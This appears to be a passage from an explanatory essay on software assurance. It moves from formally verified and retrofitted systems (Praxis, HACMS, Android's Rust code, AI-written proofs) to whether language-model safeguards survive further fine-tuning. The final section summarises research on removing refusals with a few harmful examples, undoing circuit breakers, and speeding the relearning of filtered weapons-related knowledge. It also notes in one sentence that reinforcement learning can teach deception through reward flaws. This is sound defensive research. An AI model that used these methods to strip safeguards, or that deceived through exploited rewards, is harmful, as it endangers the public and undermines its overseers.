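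This is the strongest evidence in the record that proof itself prevents defects. The testers were independent and treated all the compilers alike, and the faults they found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover. A compiler is also unusually well suited to proof, because the meaning of a C program precisely specifies what the compiled code must do.

### Ordinary software of the same period

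Steve McConnell's textbook *Code Complete* (2004) puts the industry average at about 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered code. All five Praxis projects had lower error rates. Amey also makes closer comparisons, rating CDIS nearly ten times better than similar air traffic systems and MULTOS CA about two and a half times better than the space shuttle's software.

Some companies reached similar rates without formal proof. McConnell quotes 0.5 defects per thousand lines for products that Microsoft's applications division released in the early 1990s, which is lower than the figure for CDIS. In the Team Software Process, engineers keep detailed records of their time and mistakes and use them to plan later work. The process does not require proof or a particular programming language. Chapman acknowledges that projects using it can also reach 0.1 defects per thousand lines. The low rates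 at Praxis may therefore be due as much to careful people checking their work early as to mathematics.

### Does a late repair cost more?

Supporters of correctness by construction usually argue that it pays for itself because faults caught early are cheap to fix. This idea owes much to the software engineer Barry Boehm, whose *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) collected data from several large projects. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design. For small, non-critical systems, they put the ratio at about five.

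Chapman's account of SPARK describes an extreme case in which engineers spent about 30 person-days testing a program on its target hardware without finding a simple error in how the program used data. The SPARK tool detected the error, and locating and analysing the faulty code took about an hour.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested the general rule that faults take much longer to fix if they stay in a project for several stages than if they are caught immediately. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, they examined records from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in repair time. They suggest the effect may be a historical relic that now appears only in certain kinds of project.

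All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, so the results may not apply to badly organised projects, where late faults could be harder to fix. The study also measured how long developers took to fix each fault, not the harm it did to users. A fault in SHOLIS could have led to the loss of a helicopter, even if the code was quick to correct.

Even so, it isn't safe to assume that early checking will save 100 times its cost. SHOLIS provides better evidence for checking early, because its team measured how many faults each activity found and how long each one took. King and colleagues also report that the specification faults took little effort to fix, but they didn't measure how much effort the same faults would have taken to fix later.

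### What caused the low defect rates?

A customer in the US Department of Defense paid for a more direct comparison. It gave two contractors the same specification, budget and deadline for a door that opens with a card and a PIN. One followed a conventional process rated at the second-highest of five levels on an industry scale. The other used mathematical specifications and generated its code from them automatically. The customer also hid two faults in the specification to see who would notice.

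In *Producing More Reliable Software*, Widmaier, Smidts and Huang (2000) report that the formal team found the two hidden faults, while the conventional team found neither. Independent testers then ran 7,000 tests on each program. The formal team's program handled 77% of transactions without a serious failure and the conventional team's handled 56%, both short of the 99% target.

The formal team had planned to prove its specification correct but lost the time to a bug in its code generator, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether proof helps. It suggests that careful specification helps, although with only one team on each side, the difference could have come from the people. The results are also a reason to be wary of self-reported quality, since the conventional team had called its software "100% reliable" and the formal team believed that its program was correct and complete.

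Developers supplied most of the other evidence themselves. Praxis sold the method, counted the defects and chose which projects to present. Chapman describes one failure, where a team wrote its control software in the ordinary way and planned to convert it to SPARK after testing. Progress slowed badly, and the finished system did not meet its requirements. Chapman blames the late conversion, but the table leaves out that project and lists only successes, so it cannot show how often the method fails.

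The teams were also unusually expert. All four engineers who worked on proof for SHOLIS had years of experience with formal methods. Barnes and colleagues left open whether anyone outside Praxis could use the process as successfully, and whether it would work for very large systems. They mention a trial with student interns but give no results. In *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, Hall calls the method's benefits considerable but "not an automatic consequence" of adopting it.

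Size is a smaller concern than it was in 2006, because Barnes later reported a Praxis system of about 150,000 lines of SPARK. Stable requirements may matter more. The NSA's change to Tokeneer was only a mild test of the process. King and colleagues attribute part of their success to SHOLIS's simple design, one program running on one processor. Many commercial products, by contrast, change every week and depend on software others wrote.

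Independent researchers have found it hard to separate the method's effect from other influences. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, studied CDIS after Praxis had built it, and warn that evaluating a technology only after using it makes careful analysis "difficult if not impossible". King and colleagues cite this study as evidence that formal specification leads to simpler code, while *Comments on Formal Methods Application* calls the results inconclusive. Osaiweran, Schuts and colleagues compared formally developed code at Philips Healthcare with code written in other ways, and observed far fewer defects and higher productivity with formal development. Comparing code within one company helps, but the company may have chosen the formal method for parts that suited it.

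A randomised trial could settle the question. A sponsor might commission the same 20,000-line system from 30 teams and randomly assign ten to correctness by construction. Another ten would use a disciplined method without proof, such as the Team Software Process. The last ten would build the system in the usual way, then use the same analysis tools to find and repair faults in the finished program. If Chapman is right that nobody can polish dirt, the last ten would do worst.

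Every team would have the same budget, including testing, and the same changes to the requirements halfway through. Testers would count defects by a single rule without knowing which method each team had used, and the results would include teams that failed to finish. If one method left 0.1 defects per thousand lines and another left 0.5, a comparison of two programs might find only 2 defects in one and 10 in the other, a difference that could easily reflect the teams' skill. With ten teams per method, the totals would be about 20 and 100. Thirty professional teams would be very expensive. AI coding agents could do the same work for far less money, but they may not make the same mistakes as people.

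## How well safety has been added to existing software

Chapman's warning that nobody can polish dirt is bad news for most organisations, because they already depend on software that wasn't written with proof in mind. Klein and colleagues (2018) point out in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that engineers rarely get to build a secure system from scratch and usually have to improve the one they have.

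### Finding and patching faults

When somebody finds a fault in released software, the developers write a correction (a patch) and users install it. Many developers also look for faults by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes.

Each patch removes a known fault, but nobody can tell from the number of patches how many remain. If a company fixes 50 faults one year and 20 the next, its program may have improved, or its testers may have had less time.

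Faults can also survive extensive testing. Curtail's *Claude Mythos Is Now Hunting Your Memory-Safety Bugs* describes one in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, that went undetected through 16 years and more than five million automated tests until Claude Mythos found it in April 2026. It appears only when a video frame has exactly 65,536 slices, which a random test is very unlikely to try. Other faults never cause a crash. A billing system, for example, can show customers each other's invoices and keep running normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, which break the unwritten rules of how a program should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

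Patching does have a measurable effect over the years. Google (2024) found that vulnerabilities, the faults an attacker could exploit, disappear from ageing code at a roughly constant rate, much as radioactive atoms decay. If the average vulnerability lasts L years, the share left after t years is

e^(−t/L).

If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, which is similar to Google's experience, five-year-old code keeps about 13.5% (e^(−2)) of its original vulnerabilities, 7.4 times fewer than new code has. With the lifetimes found in a large study of open-source software, it has 3.4 times fewer.

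However, researchers can measure a vulnerability's lifetime only after somebody has found it, so the formula leaves out any that nobody finds. Google concluded that patching and fuzzing are both useful but cannot provide high assurance.

### Retrofitting a helicopter

HACMS, the US military research programme that put verified software on real vehicles, tried a more thorough kind of retrofit. It first gave professional attackers six weeks with each vehicle and its source code. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could order a small quadcopter in flight to ignore its operator, and they could also crash the operator's computer and take over the controls. They also broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

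Researchers came closer to rebuilding the quadcopter's software than repairing it. They rewrote most of the important parts in Ivory, a new language that rules out memory errors. The new software had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and kept nearly all of the original functions. The attackers spent another six weeks on it and failed to break in.

The helicopter is a better test of retrofitting because more of its old software stayed in use. Klein and colleagues describe a simplified version of the work on its mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and controls the camera.

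1. Engineers moved the existing software into a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Underneath it they put seL4, the verified kernel that keeps programs apart. This step added no security, but it made the next one possible.
2. They split the software into separate compartments, one for talking to the ground station and one for navigating by camera, with a small shared component for the network. The compartments could exchange messages only through a few narrow channels.
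3. They rewrote the most critical parts, including the code that checks whether a command really comes from the ground station, as small programs running directly on seL4. The camera software stayed in its virtual machine, on an ordinary copy of the Linux operating system.
4. They worked out what the whole arrangement could guarantee, given how much they trusted each part.

Boeing's own engineers did most of this work, although they were not experts in proof.

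Much of the system remained unverified. The team expected the camera's copy of Linux to contain vulnerabilities. The networking code was ordinary C. An attacker who took it over could have tampered with messages but not forged a command, because the messages were encrypted. Ivory prevented crashes and memory errors in the rewritten parts but did not show that those parts behaved correctly. The proofs covered the kernel and some of the code connecting the compartments, but the argument that the whole aircraft was secure was informal. The programme also assumed that the hardware was correct, and most of its tests excluded attacks that required physical access.

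The organisers then gave the attackers full administrator control of the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken into it. In a test on the quadcopter in flight, the attackers destroyed the camera application but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. They had no more success with the helicopter. In a final demonstration in 2017, with a safety pilot on board, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance attacked the helicopter. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter flew its course and the pilot never touched the controls. According to the seL4 project's website, hackers at the DEF CON convention also failed to take over the quadcopter in 2021.

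As long as its assumptions hold, the proof about seL4 explains why the attackers could not escape and also covers methods they never tried. Without the proof, the failed attacks would be the same sort of evidence as 10,000 trick requests that all failed.

Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for properties that engineers can enforce by controlling which parts can communicate. Suppose the helicopter used its camera to check that nobody was standing on the landing pad. The compartment would stop a faulty camera program from taking over the controls, but the program could still report that the pad was empty when somebody was there.

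HACMS also partly supports Chapman. One lesson Fisher and colleagues draw from it is "Don't verify existing code artefacts", for two reasons. Anyone trying to prove something about old code must first work out from the code and its documentation what it was meant to do. The original programmers, who did not expect to need a proof, will also have made choices that make one harder. The HACMS researchers instead proved properties of seL4 and the new parts, and put the old parts where they could do little harm.

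### Android's old code and new code

Google took a different approach with Android, its phone operating system. Much of Android is written in C and C++, where a small mistake can let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Attackers often exploit these errors. Rust, a newer language, is used for similar work, but its compiler rejects most programs that could make such errors.

Around 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. It left the old code mostly alone apart from fixing bugs. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time.

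A share can fall simply because other problems become more common, so the counts are important too. SecurityWeek gives 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019 and 85 for 2022, and Google projected 36 for 2024. If the counts and percentages cover the same reports, vulnerabilities of other kinds numbered

223 ÷ 0.76 − 223 ≈ 70 in 2019,

36 ÷ 0.24 − 36 = 114 in 2024.

The fall in memory errors was therefore real, but Rust did not make Android safer in every respect.

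Google says the number fell so far, even with most of the code still in unsafe languages, because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. Programmers were adding fewer vulnerabilities, while people kept finding and fixing the older ones. Patching therefore contributed to the drop. In a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, Google added that rewriting old code brings smaller returns as the code ages. Google also worked separately to harden the old code and thinks this may have helped, but nobody has measured how much.

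By 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability:

1 ÷ 5 million lines = 0.2 per million lines.

Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Vander Stoep describes the rate in Android's Rust code as more than a thousand times lower.

A rate based on a single fault is uncertain, and Google caught this one before any public release. But if Google had found six, the rate would still be only 1.2 per million. The measured rate for Rust may also be too low because people have had less time to search the newer code. If they have found only a tenth of its vulnerabilities, the true rate is 2 per million, still 500 times lower than for C and C++. Google did not assign programs to languages at random, so the Rust programs may have been easier to write safely, but that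 seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Writing safer code did not slow Google's developers down. Among medium and large changes, they withdrew Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. The two groups of programmers overlapped considerably, so the comparison is fairer than most in the Praxis record. These figures are good evidence for prevention in new code but little evidence for repair, since Google did not make most of its changes to the old code.

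### Can AI prove old code correct?

Labour was always the main obstacle to proving properties of existing code. AI is well suited to this work because a proof checker rejects any mistake. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a model can get a proof wrong many times and try again.

Researchers have tested AI on the theorems behind seL4, whose original proof took experts many years. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model that proved 52% of 660 theorems. The best earlier result, on a different selection, was 27%. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved up to 77.6% of another set. Their model suggests one proof step at a time, and conventional tools repair the steps that the proof checker rejects, discard dead ends and try to prove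 whatever remains. When experts worked with the system, it cut their proof-writing effort by 71% on average.

Both models had learned from human proofs of other seL4 theorems, and the owner of an ordinary old program would have no such proofs. Their absence may matter less than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues' model also proved 54% of the theorems in three unrelated security projects. The bigger advantage was that people had already written the specification and broken the problem into theorems.

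A larger project in October 2026 started from ordinary code instead. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, a formal methods firm, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), each library already had fuzzing tests, which try a sample of possible inputs. The researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. The proofs came to about 180 million lines.

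Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading structured documents. Such evidence of how many errors remain after testing and patching is rare. The work also counts against Chapman's view and the advice of Fisher and colleagues, because it shows that protection against memory errors, at least, can now be added to libraries whose developers had not designed them for proof.

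A program can avoid every memory error and still give the wrong answer. Proving that it gives the right answer requires a specification of what that answer is. Claude could do this for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, because zlib has a published standard. Most programs have no such standard. *The proof is in the spec* (Ammann, Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) treats specification as the hard part once proofs are easy to produce. It gives the example of an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. The fixes were real, but they did not show that the code was now correct.

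AI can write specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that studied three existing programs, wrote specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human help. The agents found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. But someone still has to judge whether the theorems cover what the drone's owner cares about.

Anything outside the proof can also still fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in the supporting code supplied with Lean, the language used for the proof. Anthropic's proofs cover libraries compiled for RISC-V processors, which are much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs. Proofs for x86 are harder, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents one that covers the execution of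 an entire Linux program.

### Translating old code into Rust

AI can also translate old C code into Rust, which gives an existing program some of the benefits of Android's new code. Google's security team did this with giflib, a library for reading GIF images, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). The new version ran as fast as the old one, but people had to supervise the translation.

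To check a translation, engineers can use differential fuzzing, which feeds the same inputs to both versions and compares the results, but such a test is easy to set up badly. Engineers at Runtime Verification, where Tolmach and Klaus work, translated part of the Linux kernel that had contained a known vulnerability. One piece of the C code counted how much memory it would need, and another piece then wrote more than that. If the engineers had given the code plenty of memory during the test, the fault could not have appeared, and they would have wrongly concluded that the bug was absent.

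Differential fuzzing tests only a sample of the possible inputs, so it can miss rare differences. An exact translation will also copy any logic bugs in the original. With a specification, proof can help with both problems. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptography library, in Rust and proving the new code correct in Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), ordinary software engineers wrote the Rust code, without keeping to a special subset of the language to make proof easier. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used AI to complete similar proofs for cryptographic code already in production. Rust's rules probably make such proofs easier, because they remove some of the ambiguity that SPARK's designers had to ban.

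### Isolation and repair

The HACMS engineers left the helicopter's camera software as easy to break into as it was before the retrofit, but breaking into it no longer gave an attacker control of the aircraft. The team could justify its confidence because it had to trust only the barrier and a few small programs, and it had a proof for the most important part of the barrier.

Repair changes the faulty part itself. It is the only option when people need that part to give correct results, as they would if the camera had to check the landing pad. But it is much harder to be sure that a repair has worked, because the faults could be anywhere in the code. The 123 libraries show that AI can now repair old code and prove that a whole class of errors is gone, but not that repair can match correctness by construction for every kind of defect.

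Patching alone looks far too slow. At Google's rate of decay, old code would reach a thousandth of its original vulnerability density after

2.5 × ln(1,000) ≈ 17 years,

and after about 28 years at the slower rate in the open-source study. Both estimates assume that nobody adds new faults in the meantime. Android's Rust code had a density at least that low within a few years of being written.

AI might make repair much faster, and researchers could test this on the 123 libraries. They could compare the repaired libraries with similar ones that have had only ordinary patching, and with libraries whose developers specified them and proved them correct from the start. The repaired libraries would have to keep their original design, since a rewrite would not test repair. Independent testers would spend the same time on each library and count every kind of defect, including wrong answers.

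Two teams working separately could also estimate how many defects both had missed. Suppose one team finds 12 defects in a repaired library of 100,000 lines and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's defects, which suggests that it finds about half of all defects. The estimated total is then

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20,

or 0.2 per thousand lines. The teams have found 16 different defects between them, so about four remain. If repaired libraries regularly came out below 0.1 per thousand lines, the rate that Praxis advertised, and no worse than the libraries built with proof, that would be strong evidence that repair alone is enough. The estimate would probably be too low, though, because some defects are so obscure that neither team has much chance of finding them, like the one that needed exactly 65,536 slices.

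## Whether safeguards survive further training

A language model's safety training is less secure than a repair to a conventional program, which stays in place until somebody edits that part of the code. The same weights hold the safety training and everything else the model has learned, and any further training can change all of them.

Further training is routine. A company may fine-tune a model through the developer's service, which means training it a little more on the company's own examples. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model on their own machines. The developer's filters and monitors do not apply there, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Critics of adding safety after pretraining predict that it will wear off with further training, while safety built in during pretraining will last.

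### Why added safety may be shallow

Early tests supported the critics. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and other institutions fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for 20 cents. The model would then answer nearly any harmful request, according to *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), an article from Stanford University's AI institute. A customer could also weaken the safeguards by accident by fine-tuning on a popular set of harmless examples.

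Researchers have explained this fragility in several ways. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 argument by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that makes them seem to have changed. A little more training can then revive the hidden ability. On this view, the charity's assistant could still read out donor records, and its refusals would be a layer on top.

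Li and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues found safety training mostly changes the first few words of a response. The rest tends to follow from those words, so a model that begins with "Sure, here is" instead of "I'm sorry, but" is likely to comply rather than refuse. Further training that makes the model more likely to begin with "Sure" therefore removes much of the protection.

Ji and colleagues explain this fragility with a theory that further training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one. An aligned model therefore tends to revert toward its pretrained behavior. Olmo 3 was trained on more than 130 times as much text in pretraining as in post-training, so by this theory its safety training would be much easier to undo than its pretraining.

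Later work has found that a lot depends on how the further training is done. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) further trained four models that had ordinary safety post-training, using maths or programming problems. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to copy worked solutions, with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for correct ones. They then measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and willingness to accept shutdown.

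Supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned to copy solutions, shifted the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning shifted them by 1.5. Of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour, 18 clearly changed after supervised fine-tuning and only three after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning improved about as many scores as it worsened. In a further test on two of the models, a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions cut the shift from 4.7 points to 2.3, but it also reversed some of the improvements.

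Safeguards added by ordinary post-training can therefore survive some kinds of further training quite well, as Kutasov and colleagues also found when they gave their models more reinforcement learning. But maths and programming answers are easy to check, and Elcock and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can itself teach deception when a model can exploit flaws in the reward. Someone who wants to remove the safeguards will also choose a method more likely to damage them.

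### Deep Ignorance

If late training only hides dangerous knowledge, a developer could try to stop the model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this by pretraining several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on the ordinary text and others after removing much of the text about dangerous biology.

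Their filter first searched every pretraining document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from biology papers. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks, so they were kept. A small classifier then screened the rest to determine which to remove. Because most documents needed only a word search, filtering used just 0.83% as much computing power as training the model.

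For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. On one set of labelled examples, the search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on weapons-related biology whose questions are not dangerous in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, whereas random guessing should score 25%. They therefore dropped the 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly when shown only the answer choices.

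On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strictly filtered one 34.7%. The share of above-chance accuracy that survived was

(34.7 − 25) ÷ (43.2 − 25) = 9.7 ÷ 18.2 ≈ 53%.

Filtered models scored no better than chance in a harder format where they could not compare the possible answers. Some of the remaining 53% may therefore come from skill at multiple-choice exams. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

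### Filtering against a late safeguard

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards that developers can add after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains the model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity, while harmless text is processed as before. As long as nobody changed the weights, the two methods did about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better in the harder format. This suggests that a safeguard added after pretraining can work about as well as filtering for a model that stays on the developer's servers and that customers can't fine-tune.

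The difference appeared when the team trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, even though the articles had nothing to do with weapons. The filtered models' scores on the biology exam did not rise.

The team then trained the models on the kind of biology that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, covering 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the late safeguards could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues compare their attack with those in ten earlier papers, none of which used as many steps.

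Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack text was about 0.06% of what the model had seen in training, and each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect collecting suitable text to be harder, since the WMDP exams and their training material cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody knows how much a determined group would need to spend to collect material that is actually dangerous.

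The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents full of false biology late in training. This did not work, and the models often scored higher on the exam afterwards. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

### Ignorant models that learn fast

A model that lacks some knowledge may still pick it up quickly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show this with a very small example. Suppose the right answer is always equal to the input x, which is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts a × x, where a is its only weight. At a = 0 the model predicts 0 every time, so its output contains no information about the answer. Its error is

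½ × (a − 1)².

The slope of this error at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is now always right.

Rosati and colleagues then tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. The weights of a language model can be written in different but mathematically equivalent forms, which give the same answers but learn at different speeds. The researchers gave each model a short course of 293 training steps on biology questions, repeated it three times, and measured accuracy on questions they had held back:

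| Model | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered, as released | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 45.3% |
| Filtered, in a form that learns faster | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, in a form that learns more slowly | 42.7% |

Changing the form of the filtered model removed more than half of its disadvantage on these questions and all of it on the questions used for training. The unfiltered model could also be made to look more resistant than the filtered one without losing any knowledge. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker accounts for this, though they say it can still be useful.

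The test was much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and its results varied by several points across three repeats. It does not show that the filtered models would lose their resistance sooner in a long attack. The result still matters for assurance, because proving that a model was not trained on certain documents does not prove that it would be slow to learn them.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) supports the view that filtering delays an attacker. The study's models have up to 3 billion parameters and learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the pretraining data made the models worse at viral proteins and left their other abilities intact. Later training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, though larger models needed more computing power to recover it.

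Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to lengthen the delay by suppressing the unwanted knowledge throughout pretraining. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. They filtered out the fifth of the text most related to medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

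They measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. For their largest models, with about a billion parameters, the amounts were:

| Method | Medical text needed |
| --- | --- |
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
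| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

With suppression, the attack took about 20 times as much training as with filtering alone. In the smallest models it took only three times as much, so the trend with size is encouraging, and the models' general ability hardly suffered. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can do something in pretraining that is hard to match later. But the attack still needed only two million tokens, the equivalent of a few hundred research papers. When the researchers continued the attack, the suppressed model ended up no worse at medical questions than the one with token filtering.

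### What filtering cannot fix

Filtered models can still use dangerous information if somebody gives it to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering. Models with both resisted the widest range of attacks, but every combination failed when the team trained a model further and also gave it the abstract.

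O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the abstract with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model may add little. A company that keeps control of its model could even benefit from the weakness by leaving virology out of the model and connecting a virology database only for trusted users. This would serve a similar purpose to GRAM's detachable modules.

Filtering also seems to do little about a model's habits. Maini and colleagues found that training only on the safest text made a model less safe, which appears to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two studies concern different kinds of harm. A model can explain how to modify a virus only if it has learned precise facts that appear in few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Insulting somebody or going along with a harmful request takes only a general tendency,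 which a model can pick up from almost any text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on two models from the SafeLM project, one ordinary and one trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. After about 1,200 steps of training on harmful answers, the filtered model was only slightly safer than the ordinary one. It was also much more vulnerable to one type of trick prompt. Circuit breaking worked well on both. These results fit the explanation, but the models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers warn against assuming that larger models would behave the same way.

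If they are right, filtering builds in ignorance, and a developer who wants a model to refuse or to be honest has to train it to. SafeLM is therefore a better test of whether good behavior learned early lasts, because it was trained on rewritten text and refusals as well as filtered text.

### SafeLM after more training

SafeLM kept far more of its safety than an ordinary model after both were trained on school maths. To explain this, Maini and colleagues argue that late training can remove risks a model has learned superficially, but not those it absorbed deeply early in pretraining.

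Training on harmful examples is a much harder test, and SafeLM failed it. After Li and colleagues trained it this way, it complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, as did an ordinary model. SafeLM's rate stayed above 60% even with the special search procedure that uses its warning markers.

Li and colleagues' own model, which had learned from pretraining onward to check its writing, also lost some of its safety after harmless maths training. Attacks on it then succeeded 20.75% of the time, but none succeeded when the developer took precautions, such as mixing in a few safety examples. Under harmful training, the model kept checking its writing for longer if it had learned to do so in both pretraining and post-training rather than in post-training alone.

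### Passing SafeLM's safety to other models

Few developers will pretrain a new model just to make it safer. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary model could acquire SafeLM's durable safety through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's predictions. The teacher is usually larger and more capable than the student, but here the teacher was SafeLM and the first student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size.

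The student reads a prompt taken from SafeLM's safety texts and writes its own continuation. At each word, the researchers compare the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the possible next words. If the student gives a word probability p and the teacher gives it q, the penalty at that point is the sum, over the possible words, of

p × ln(p ÷ q).

Suppose that after a harmful request the student gives "Sure" a probability of 80% and "Sorry" 20%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The penalty is

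0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36.

If training moves the student to 20% and 80%, the penalty falls to about 0.04. The student also trains on ordinary conversations and standard safety examples so it stays useful. The safety penalty counts for 70% of the total and this other training for 30%.

Shang and colleagues then trained every model on school maths and measured the attack success rate before and after, averaged over four sets of harmful requests. They measured general ability before the maths training, as the average score on four standard tests.

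| Model | Before maths | After maths | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 with safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 taught by SafeLM on its own writing | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| SmolLM2 taught on SafeLM's writing | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2 taught by a post-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |

All five models looked safe before the maths training. Afterwards, the student whose own writing SafeLM had corrected was much safer than the model with ordinary post-training, and just as capable. Training a student to copy SafeLM's writing did not help, probably because SafeLM seldom writes the unsafe text that the student needs to learn to avoid. In the last row, a teacher that had learned its safety only in post-training produced a student whose safety did not last, so distillation alone cannot explain the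 first student's result.

The method also worked on larger models from another family, though less well. These models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match up the tokens. After maths training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters complied with 11.9% of harmful requests if it had been trained with SafeLM as its teacher, and 16.7% if it had only had ordinary safety post-training. The difference was bigger for a model that handles images as well as text, which complied with 8.8% with SafeLM as its teacher and 33.3% without, after training on science questions.

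Shang and colleagues used one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* as a teacher to remove biology knowledge from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and compared the result with conventional unlearning. After both models were trained on maths, the conventionally unlearned model's score on the harder form of the WMDP-Bio exam rose from 28.1% to 36.3%, which suggests that it had recovered some of the knowledge. The filtered model's student barely changed, from 31.3% to 32.0%. But it started with a higher score, and its general ability was 5.5 points lower than that of the conventionally unlearned model.

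These results complicate the case for building safety in, because distillation adds a safeguard after the student model's pretraining. That safeguard survives further training better than ordinary post-training does. Someone still has to pretrain a safe teacher, but one small teacher may be enough for many other models.

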